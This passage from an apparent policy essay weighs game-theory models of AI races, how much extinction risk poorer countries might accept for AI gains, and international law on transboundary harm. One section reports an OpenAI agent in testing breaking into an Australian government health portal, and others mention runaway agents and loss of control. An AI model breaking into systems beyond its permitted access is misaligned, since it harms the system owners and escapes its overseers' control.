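Here *q* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing helps. B is larger when there is less uncertainty about the technology. A state is more willing to pause if it has a big lead or coming second would not be very bad.

Roussel and colleagues call the four combinations of best replies strategic worlds. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", each will pause only if it expects the other to do so. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. The table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (B = 1.5).

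| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Outcome if the states are evenly matched | Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Outcome if the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Preemption | Below 1.0 | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Trust | 1.0 to 3.7 | Subversion |
| Above 8.9 | Safe Harmony | Above 3.7 | Safe Harmony |

A *C* of 1.6 means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. A government that regards foreign domination as almost as bad as extinction would have a *C* near zero and would race, while one that thinks extinction is many times worse would pause. But if *W* is below about 0.4, evenly matched states do best to answer a pause with a pause, no matter how small *C* is.

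The paper's 15% risk has a weak basis because it comes partly from the share of researchers in the 2023 survey who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that share is not a probability of disaster. With a 5% risk, evenly matched states would need a *C* of at least 2.9 before a mutual pause was stable. In this model a lower risk also brings less extra speed, so the threshold changes less than one might expect.

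Even in Preemption, two evenly matched states would both be better off if they both paused. A binding agreement would serve each government's selfish interest and protect everyone else as a side effect. Roussel and colleagues argue that such a pause is becoming more plausible because governments and the public see loss of control as increasingly damaging. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These show concern but are weak evidence of what a government would give up in a real contest. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe.

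Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue more generally that racing is in nobody's interest. Dung also co-authored the Roussel model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Advocates of racing believe that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else. They see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

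Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because racing leaves less time for safety research and diplomacy and may provoke a nuclear power to attack before its rival gains a decisive advantage. A country whose AI obeyed instructions could still face such an attack, or a group that used obedient AI to seize power. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres, so a lead may not bring lasting dominance.

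These numbers show only the order of the outcomes. Racing no longer gains anything against a rival that holds back, but it still gives 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races, so it never does worse than holding back. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that it does, and that verified agreements and perhaps carefully limited threats could help. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

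### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan, deals with something close to that case. Two countries are about to reach AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. The payoffs are:

- leading: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- following: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

*V* is the value of AGI, *S* is the share of that value the follower gets, and π is the chance that the system is safe. *D* is the damage each country suffers if the system is unsafe, and *I* is the cost of the investment. A country deploys when leading is better than following. The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice.

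Suppose the winner takes everything, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. A country that fears being second will deploy once *V* passes 11. If it weighed the expected damage against the gain, it would wait until *V* passed 122. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because countries deploy there even though they expect to lose. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the upper limit rises to 233 but the lower one stays at 11, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow the race.

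The damage cancels out even if one country would suffer more than the other, because each compares its own loss if it leads with its own loss if it follows. But if a country thinks its system is safer than its rival's, the damage no longer cancels out and gives it another reason to deploy first. In the example, a country that believes it has a one-percentage-point advantage in safety would be willing to deploy AGI even if the technology had no value to it. If both countries believe their own system is safer, fear of extinction speeds up the race.

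Tan's result contradicts the Roussel model because the two models differ on what restraint achieves. In Tan's model, a country that waits faces the same danger from its rival's system, so waiting makes it no safer. In the Roussel model, a country that pauses may still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe. Nuclear deterrence is closer to the Roussel model, since a government that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive. So is the position of a country with a secure lead of a year or two. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring showed the rival to be far behind, the leader could safely wait. When the rival is weeks away and certain to deploy, self-interest offers much less protection.

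Sharing the value of AGI would also help. With the numbers above, the follower would need to receive about 48% of that value before both countries waited as long as a planner acting for both would want.

The same logic can apply to companies. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of disaster. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026), Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

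This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A firm might want a common speed limit but be unwilling to slow down alone. Voluntary restraint can still help in the model, however. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can also lower the risk, because they put some of the extra into safety.

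### What changes when other countries are counted

The race models mainly describe the racing countries. Even the planner in Tan's model adds up the welfare of only the two racing countries, so it counts the damage as 2*D*, once for each country.

Adding other countries to these models would reduce how much risk is worth taking, but it would not change what the racers do, because the added countries would have no move to make. In Tan's example, a planner acting for both racers would deploy AGI only once it was worth 233. If the racers are the United States and China, which have 21% of the world's people, counting the same loss for each person elsewhere raises the total damage from 2*D* to about 9.5*D*, and the required value to about 1,070. Two governments could therefore make an agreement that was ideal for their own citizens and still deploy AGI far too early for the world as a whole.

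That figure assumes that other countries gain nothing. If they do gain, their benefits count towards the required value, so the racers would not have to wait for their own gains to grow as large. The Roussel model has a similar limitation, because a pause in it does not delay anyone's medicines or economic growth. In the model, a country outside the race cannot win, so it would always want both racers to pause. But a poor country that expected large benefits from AI might not be willing to wait.

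## The view that other countries gain enough to share the risk

Several governments of countries without frontier AI developers don't want AI development slowed for their sake. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could help to wage war, but also expected it to transform healthcare, farming and education. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) also quotes the prime ministers of Bangladesh and DR Congo, who feared that their countries would get too little AI.

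The externality argument works only if people outside the frontier countries gain little from frontier AI. Defenders of the opposing view think these people gain a lot. They can still believe that the risk of extinction is high, since they claim that most of the world's people would find it worth taking.

Other countries could gain from AI in several ways. A nurse in Kano can use the same free chatbot as a nurse in Boston. If a developer publishes a model's weights, local companies can adapt it to their own languages and run it without paying the developer. A new medicine works wherever patients can get it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes an example Dario Amodei gave the UN Security Council on 23 September, Anthropic's announced discovery of a molecular machine that might provide a new way to edit genes. In the same speech,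 Amodei warned that people could use AI to develop biological weapons and that developers could lose control of it.

### The American case for speed

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States at that Council meeting. He argued that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). He also warned against letting international talks drift toward global governance (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

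Kratsios (2026) had given fuller reasons that February in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said that a focus on safety and speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thought the world had abandoned for decades. He said that more than three quarters of the billion people on the leading American AI platforms already live outside the United States. He also said that American export and development agencies would help poorer countries pay for AI systems, and that volunteers would help install them.

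The speech was partly a sales pitch, and in it Kratsios conceded that developing countries are falling behind, which he blamed on a shortage of finance and technical skill. Faster progress at the frontier would not fix either shortage, so his diagnosis supports cheap loans and technical training more clearly than speed. A better argument for speed is that cheap models tend to follow expensive ones. If one year's best model leads to a cheap one a year or two later, a pause at the frontier eventually delays the cheap models too.

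President Trump gave a different reason in his own UN speech. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". His argument is about American advantage and does not depend on other countries gaining anything.

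China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the UN Security Council that AI should remain "a shared asset for all humanity" and called for more open-source cooperation, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Both frontier countries therefore promise to share AI's benefits, though both also want foreign customers and influence.

### Why poorer people might accept more risk

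Jones says that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. Extra consumption improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's. In Jones's model with log utility, a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption to an average American, but only 3.7 times their own yearly consumption to someone who consumes a tenth as much.

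In the simpler version of the model, Americans should never switch on an AI system with a 2% yearly risk of extinction. A country whose people consume a tenth as much as Americans should run it for 13 years, until a year of life is worth five times yearly consumption and its people consume 37% as much as Americans do now. Over those 13 years, it would accept a 23% chance of extinction.

The next table uses the fuller version, with figures calculated by putting different starting incomes and growth rates into Jones's formula with log utility. For a country at a tenth of American consumption, lifetime welfare per person is 3.7/0.02 + 0.02/0.0004 = 235 without AI, and 435 if growth rises to 10%. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 235/435 = 46%.

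| Consumption per person | Cutoff if growth stays at 2% | Rises to 3% | Rises to 6% | Rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American level | 0 | 7% | 22% | 36% |
| A tenth of it | 0 | 10% | 30% | 46% |
| A fiftieth of it | 0 | 14% | 39% | 56% |

The bottom row roughly represents the least developed countries, since Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times theirs. Poverty raises the cutoff in every column except the first, where people gain nothing and so have no reason to risk their lives, however poor they are.

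Poor countries also wouldn't necessarily refuse a risk that a rich one accepts just because they gain less. A country whose people consume a fiftieth as much as Americans would accept a 39% risk even if its growth rose only to 6%, giving it half the extra growth that the United States gets in the last column. The United States would accept a 36% risk.

Log utility favors taking risks, however, and the obvious alternative, a risk aversion of 2, fails for poor countries. Jones's formula (*u* = 7 − 1/*c*) then treats life on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, as worse than death. At a tenth of American consumption, each year has a utility of −3 and the cutoff is 62.5%, largely because the formula rates people's present lives as worse than death and growth would change that. At a fiftieth, lifetime welfare is −900 without AI and −67 with it, both worse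 than extinction, which is valued at zero.

Billions of people live below that line and want to go on living. The mistake is to apply Jones's constant to people with very different incomes, since he set it from Americans' spending on safety. One fix is to measure consumption relative to each country's own average and reset the constant. Suppose people at a tenth of American consumption value a year of life at 3.7 times their own yearly consumption, as they do in the log model. With risk aversion of 2, their cutoff is then 7.4% if growth rises to 10% and 5.6% if it rises to 6%. The American cutoff for 10% growth is 4.9%.

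On those assumptions, a poor country would still accept slightly more risk than the United States in return for half the extra growth. But if its people value a year of life at six times their own consumption, as Americans do, poverty no longer affects how much risk they would accept, and they would accept only a 3.7% risk for half the extra growth. Jones's remark is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how much people in poorer countries would pay for safety.

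### How medical gains change the calculation

Longer lives justify far more risk than higher incomes do, because each extra year of life adds nearly as much to well-being as the one before. Jones describes reductions in ordinary mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk.

In Jones's baseline, 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. This death rate accounts for half of the 2% by which the model discounts each future year. If AI halves the death rate, the discount falls to 1.5%. At American consumption, with risk aversion of 2 and growth still at 2%, lifetime welfare rises from 325 to

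*W* = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.02) = 438

and the cutoff rises from zero to 1 − 325/438 = 26%. If growth also rises to 10%, the cutoff goes up only a little more, to the 29% that Jones published. Even lowering the death rate by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, supports a 5.2% risk, slightly more than a jump to 10% growth does.

Medicine could therefore bring the cutoffs of national and global planners close together even if growth didn't spread. Suppose, in the earlier calculation with two groups of countries and again with equal starting incomes, that the frontier countries get 10% growth and a halved death rate, while the others get only the halved death rate. The cutoffs are then 29% for the frontier countries, 26% for the others and 26.5% for the world. If only the frontier countries get the medicines, the global cutoff is about 8%.

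This is also the strongest argument against a pause. If AI could halve the death rate at once, an extra 0.5% of people would die for each year of delay. If the risk of extinction were 1%, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut that risk to about 0.5%.

New medicines take years of trials and then need factories, clinics and someone to pay for them. Effective combination drugs for HIV came into use in rich countries in 1996, but reached only a small fraction of African patients until well into the next decade. Some gene therapies cost over $2 million a patient in the United States, so the treatment in Amodei's example may not help many people in Kinshasa soon. Poor countries could also save many lives with existing treatments, and those lives count in favour of taking the risk only if saving them depends on frontier AI.

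The model also gives results that are hard to believe under more extreme assumptions. If society gives much more weight to the distant future, the cutoff for infinite wealth and a halved death rate rises to 91%, even with risk aversion of 2. This is partly because a lower death rate with unchanged births makes the population grow faster, and the model counts the extra people as a gain. To check this, Jones uses a simpler model with a fixed number of births, and finds that a planner would still accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double life expectancy. Most people would probably refuse that bargain. The more modest result, that a medical gain of a tenth could justify a risk of several per cent, doesn't depend on such extreme assumptions.

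### What other countries gain today

Access to AI has spread quickly. *The Next Great Divergence*, a report from the UN Development Programme, counts 1.2 billion users within three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. The developing countries include China, so the figure overstates use in non-frontier countries. But the American platforms don't officially serve mainland China, so if Kratsios's figures are right, most of their 750 million or more foreign users live in non-frontier countries.

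Use per person is far less equal. In some rich countries two in three people use AI tools, while in many low-income ones close to 5% do. Most non-frontier countries lie between these extremes, and some of the rich ones may be gaining about as much as the United States, so whether a country is at the frontier is a poor guide to how much it benefits.

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimate the value of AI use from Anthropic's data on how people used its models between January 2025 and February 2026. They put the labour cost of the time that AI now saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. Their concentration index is close to 1 when nearly all of the value comes from a small group of professionals. It is near 1 in developing economies but averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries, where AI use often spreads to more occupations over time.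 AI use also broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language.

On this evidence, a programmer in Dhaka may gain a good deal from AI while a garment worker in the same city gains almost nothing. Saved time measures these gains only indirectly, because a worker who finishes early may not produce more. Pricing that time at local wages also makes the value of an hour saved in a poor country look small. One company's data can miss people who use a rival's free chatbot or run an open model themselves.

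How much a country gains from AI also depends on how much it pays foreign suppliers. When a Kenyan company pays an American one $1,000 for software that saves it $1,500, Kenya keeps $500. The other $1,000 becomes revenue in the United States, and most of any tax on the profit will usually go to governments other than Kenya's. Competition and open weights lower the price, so users keep more of the gain, but a single dominant supplier could take nearly all of it. GDP can overstate what a country keeps, because it includes income produced there and then paid to foreign owners. The ownership of AI companies and computing power suggests that American shareholders will collect much of the profit, but it doesn't show how much value users abroad get beyond what they pay.

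### Forecasts of who will gain

Most forecasts show richer countries gaining more from AI over the next decade. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an International Monetary Fund model of the world economy and rates each country on the share of work that AI could affect, its readiness to use AI, and its access to chips and data. Up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

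In the optimistic scenario, AI raises world GDP by nearly 4% and American GDP by 5.6% over ten years. In the pessimistic scenario, the gains are 1.3% and 1.9%. Low-income countries gain roughly half as much as advanced economies, and better preparation only partly closes that gap.

Other studies find similar obstacles:

- Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *AI meets trade*, include trade between countries and expect AI to add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to income growth per person. Their sample covers only OECD and G20 economies, so it leaves out most of the poorest countries.
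- *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, attributes smaller gains in poorer countries to their lack of knowledge-intensive services, weak digital infrastructure, low skills and limited finance.
- *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise expects larger short-run growth effects in advanced economies.

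UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that, without strong policies, AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) finds wide variation among these economies but is more hopeful, arguing that better infrastructure, skills and institutions could help them catch up.

People in a poorer country can become much better off even as it falls further behind the United States. A low-income country that gets half the American gain is still better off than before, and its risk cutoff depends on its own people's gains and losses rather than on the size of the gap.

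Some countries could also lose outright. Indian and Philippine companies sell call-centre and office work to foreign customers, who might soon give that work to AI. Cerutti and colleagues cite research on robots by Alonso and others, in which automation could lower GDP in developing countries. In Cerutti and colleagues' own model, AI could weaken rich countries' currencies against those of poorer ones, making poorer countries' exports more expensive and their imports cheaper. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find that late adopters can face slower growth at first because capital becomes more expensive. They expect the divergence between countries to be temporary but possibly long-lasting.

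The gains in the IMF forecast are also too small to justify much risk. If the 5.6% American gain builds up evenly over ten years and then lasts, it justifies an extinction risk of only about 0.7%, even with log utility. For a country with a tenth of American consumption and half the gain, the figure is about 0.5%. Gains would therefore have to be much larger than these forecasts contain to justify sharing a risk of several per cent.

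A defender can reply that the forecasts describe AI as a useful office tool, while the extinction risk comes from systems that could outthink people. Jones points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. It would be unfair to compare the benefits of the weaker technology with the risks of the stronger one. But a forecast for the weaker technology can't show how widely the gains from the stronger one would spread, and the owners of a transformative system would have more reason to keep it to themselves.

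### Access to the strongest models

A country may have many chatbot users and still lack access to the best AI. Governments can restrict exports of chips or models, and companies can offer a model only to selected customers. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that the previous American administration's "diffusion framework" had prevented AI exports and put partners such as India in a supposed second tier. President Trump repealed it. The repeal supports the claim that the United States wants to share, but it also shows that access depends on American politics. A later president could restore the limits, and the countries affected would have no vote in that decision.

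Cerutti and colleagues test a scenario in which countries that don't lead in AI have limited access to it. In that scenario, AI's effect on American growth is more than three times as large as its effect on growth in low-income countries. They expect restrictions to hurt poorer countries most because those countries have the fewest alternative suppliers.

Restrictions matter for safety as well as income. Defenders who get a powerful model first can repair their systems before attackers have it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity after recent leaps in AI models. A hospital in one of these countries could face an AI-assisted attack while its defenders still have only weaker tools, so the country would bear more of the danger with less protection.

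Yet releasing the strongest models to everyone would also give them to attackers. Open weights are the most dependable way to share a model because nobody can take them back from those who have downloaded them, but that includes terrorist groups. Dar's warning about gatekeeping is reasonable, but some gatekeeping may protect Pakistan too. A middle course is to restrict the most dangerous abilities while giving hospitals, researchers and security teams in all countries access on equal terms.

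### Evidence that would disprove "little gain"

Income growth would be the clearest evidence. If AI raised American growth from 2% to 10%, then with log utility, a country with a tenth of American consumption would accept as much risk as the United States if it got about two thirds of the extra growth. A country with a fiftieth would need 44%. Growth on that scale in Bangladesh or DR Congo would show that the premise was false for those countries. Growth should be measured in income after payments to foreign owners, and household surveys would have to show that it reached more than a professional minority. A fall in Fan and Nguyen's concentration index in poorer countries would be an early sign.

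If medicines or diagnoses that depended on frontier AI cut deaths in poor countries by a tenth, the benefit could justify a risk of catastrophe of several per cent, even if incomes barely changed. To test this, researchers would need to follow particular treatments from discovery to patients, and check how many years poor countries waited for them and what they paid.

In both cases, the gain has to come from further progress at the frontier. A farmer who gets good advice from an existing model would still get it during a pause. Comparing countries that adopted the newest models with similar ones that stayed with older, cheaper models would help to show how much the newer models add. If the older models delivered nearly all of the benefit, poor countries would have a strong interest in spreading AI and little reason to accept the risk of building the next system quickly.

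## The view that exposed countries are owed a say

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI is "a technology that will affect every State" and that every state should therefore have the chance to shape its rules. Jahangir and Hendrix quote her among leaders who mostly wanted more access to AI, but she was complaining about who decides. Even if the gas heater in the block of ten flats benefited every household on balance, the neighbours could still object that one owner installed it without asking them.

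This objection holds even if the expected welfare gains justify going ahead. In the earlier example where AI raises growth outside the frontier countries to 3%, a global planner would accept a 2% risk of extinction. If the American government took that risk after careful thought, people in Barbados would still have had no say in a decision that might kill them. Democratic theory and international law give different reasons for thinking this wrong, and they support different ways of giving exposed countries a say.

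### The democratic argument

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem that a democracy cannot decide by vote who should have a vote, because it would first need to know who may vote on that question. The usual answer is to include people who share a territory or nationality. Goodin argued that these ties matter mainly because people who live together affect one another's interests, so inclusion should depend on whose interests are affected.

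It is hard to say whose interests a decision affects. Suppose a parliament is deciding whether to permit a dangerous experiment. Foreigners downwind may die if it agrees but are unaffected if it refuses, so who should vote would depend on the result of the vote. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepted that this would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

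Many critics take that as a reason to reject the principle. American interest rates affect borrowers in Ghana, yet few people think Ghanaians should help set them. Goodin treated a worldwide electorate as an ideal and discussed substitutes for it, such as limits on what a country may do to outsiders, or a duty to compensate them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), proposed that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Everybody's life is at stake in a decision that risks extinction, and about four fifths of people live outside the frontier countries. Americans and Chinese people may have more to gain, which would raise their share of the power, but that could hardly leave everyone else with none.

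Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice may change all their lives, but they don't get a vote on whom she marries. His example differs from a catastrophe that would kill people, because people have a claim to their own lives and the rejected suitors never had a claim to the marriage.

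That difference matters because a pause in AI development would also affect people. Under Goodin's version of the principle, patients in Bangladesh who might benefit from new medicines should have a say in whether frontier countries slow down. Under a narrower version that covers only threats to what people already have, Bangladeshis could object to a risk of extinction but could not demand faster progress.

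Democracy may also depend on governments answering to their own citizens. David Miller argued in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that democracy works best among people who identify with and trust one another, and that these ties are hard to achieve far beyond a single nation. On this view, Kenyans have their own government, and an American government that gave them a say in its decisions would be failing its voters.

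This division of labour fails when a government cannot protect its own people. Kenya can set its own speed limits, but it can't stop a training run in Texas. If self-government is valuable, Kenyans lose it too when a project elsewhere kills them or ends human control. These replies better support rights to receive information, to object and get an answer, and to have some limit on the risk that others impose. They don't show that Kenyans should have the stronger right to vote on American AI policy.

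Giving governments a say would not always give their people one. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion, and some member governments don't hold free elections. Giving other governments a say might also increase the risk of catastrophe. If the governments of Nigeria and Argentina had a share in American decisions about AI, they might well vote for faster development, and supporters of the all-affected principle would have to accept the result.

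### The duty not to harm other countries

International law limits the harm one country may cause in another. The classic case concerned a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal that Canada and the United States had set up held that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the damage even though a private company ran the smelter. It let the smelter keep operating under emission limits and monitoring.

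The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury. Nobody can provide that for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, and evidence gathered afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, stated the duty more broadly in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It held that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. But it also said that environmental treaties were not meant to take away a state's right to defend itself. The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not say whether their use would be illegal if a state's survival was at stake. The judges tied on this finding, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. All the judges agreed that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and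 bring the talks to a conclusion.

A frontier government could try to use the same exception by arguing that its survival depends on staying ahead in AI, but a peacetime technology race is very different from the extreme self-defence the judges had in mind.

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international rules, extended the duty from proven harm to risk. Its 19 articles cover lawful activities that might cause significant harm in another country, whether or not the two share a border. A state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so a government that makes its best efforts has complied even if an accident happens. The greater the danger, the more care the state must take. The Commission cites an arbitration over the *Alabama*, a warship built in Britain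 for the Confederacy, in which the tribunal was not persuaded by Britain's argument that it need only take the care usual in its own affairs.

### Would the 2001 articles cover a frontier model?

The articles explicitly cover "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and the Commission wanted probability and magnitude judged together. Extinction would be disastrous, and the articles set no minimum probability, so even a risk as low as Yann LeCun's estimate might be covered.

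A sceptical government would reply that experts disagree too widely to have established any real risk. The Commission's test is whether a "properly informed observer" would recognise the risk, so a government cannot escape the duty by underestimating the danger. New evidence can also bring an activity under the rules later, as when an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous. The UN panel's findings on the Hugging Face incident could count as such evidence. Governments must also look for risks, which is hard if they mainly see the test results that developers choose to share.

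In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that two other legal principles together already oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, despite the uncertainty. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. The right to life requires governments to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

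Both principles can be challenged here. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. A pause that delayed life-saving medicines would also do irreversible harm. The main treaty on the right to life chiefly protects people within a state's territory and jurisdiction. The UN committee that monitors it extends that protection to people abroad whose lives a state's activities directly and foreseeably affect, but the United States rejects this reading, and China signed the treaty but never ratified it. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what the American government owes Americans. Meeting that duty would make foreigners safer too, but it would not give them any more say.

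The hardest requirement to apply to AI is that harm must come from an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission added this to exclude damage from monetary and economic policies, so call-centre jobs lost to AI in Manila would not count. A pandemic or a power cut is physical, but the harm must also follow from the nature of the activity and "not from an intervening policy decision". In the Commission's example of a weapons store, the articles cover the risk that the weapons will explode by accident but not the risk that a government will fire them.

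A runaway agent that shut down hospitals abroad would resemble the accidental explosion. A terrorist's use of a model to design a pathogen would be closer to the decision to fire, though it is hardly a policy decision. It would be odd for rules about hazardous activities to cover a smelter's fumes but not a machine that might kill everyone. A strict lawyer might object that training only produces a file of numbers, which has no dangerous physical properties, but the Commission admitted that it could not foresee every form of transboundary harm, and its aim was to exclude economic policy.

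If the articles apply, most duties fall on the "state of origin", the country where the work takes place. The table lists the duties as they appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001).

| What the state of origin must do | What it would mean for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Authorise the activity in advance, and any major change to it | The United States would need to license training, which it does not do now. A much larger training run could count as a major change. |
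| Assess possible harm abroad before deciding | Tests of a model's dangerous abilities would have to cover the effects on other countries. |
| Notify countries likely to be affected, send them the technical information and wait up to six months for a reply | Nearly every country would qualify, and six months is a long delay in a race. |
| Consult them on request and look for a fair balance of interests | The balance would include AI's benefits, the means of prevention and whether safer technology could do the same job. |
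| Share as much as possible, though it may withhold security and industrial secrets | The exception could cover model weights, training methods and tests involving weapons. |
| Report an emergency without delay | A government would need to hear quickly from its own companies. |

A country that has not been notified can ask to be if it has reasonable grounds to think it is at risk. Kenya, for example, could send the United States a documented request. If the United States refused, it would have to explain why and then consult with Kenya. During the talks, Kenya could ask for a temporary suspension where appropriate. But the articles also take into account the standards that a country applies at home, so Argentina, which opposes pre-emptive regulation, would have a weak case for demanding strict precautions from others.

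The articles give exposed countries no veto. If consultations fail, the state of origin can go ahead as long as it takes the others' interests into account. That is close to the weaker rights that the democratic argument best supports.

### An AI break-in across a border

Australia had reason to want such rules in 2026. On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending broke into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI says it discovered the breach 54 days later, and it told the government 30 days after that (Stone, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, 2026). The warning went to a department's generic email address, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government found no sign that the agent had reached personal records.

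OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to work with the country on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. The damage was probably too small to meet the Commission's threshold of significant harm. But unlike the Hugging Face break-in, this incident affected another country, and Australia depended on a foreign company's own investigation for what it knew.

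Xinhua reported that Yoshua Bengio asked the UN Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. The Center on International Cooperation describes "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" from the same period. Under the 2001 articles, a country at risk of significant harm would be entitled to a warning whether or not it built frontier AI.

### How binding the law is

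*Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, an International Law Commission page last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on the articles, and states have not agreed one since. Some of the duties in the articles still bind states as customary law. In river disputes in South and Central America, the International Court of Justice held that states must assess projects that might significantly harm a neighbour's environment. If the assessment confirms the risk, they must notify and consult the neighbour, though the court has never applied these rules to software.

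The International Law Commission took up due diligence again in 2025. The project's first report, in April 2026, acknowledged that this area was unclear, according to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that the law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be built on their territory. It warns that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, that some harms may be unforeseeable and that no central body enforces the rules.

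Attribution may be the smallest of these problems, because Canada was held responsible for a private smelter, and a government breaches a duty of due diligence through its own failure to control what companies do. Enforcement is much harder. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that liability rules confined to one territory are increasingly inadequate for AI, and outlines a global system of compensation. Such a system could have paid for repairs to Australia's portal, but no system could compensate the victims of an extinction.

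The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, adopted a resolution on harm to places outside any country, such as the high seas. The resolution covers low probabilities of disaster and treats the duties involved as owed to all states. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a country such as Barbados could complain about the risk without showing that it was in more danger than others. However, the resolution is not binding and deals only with the environment.

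### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

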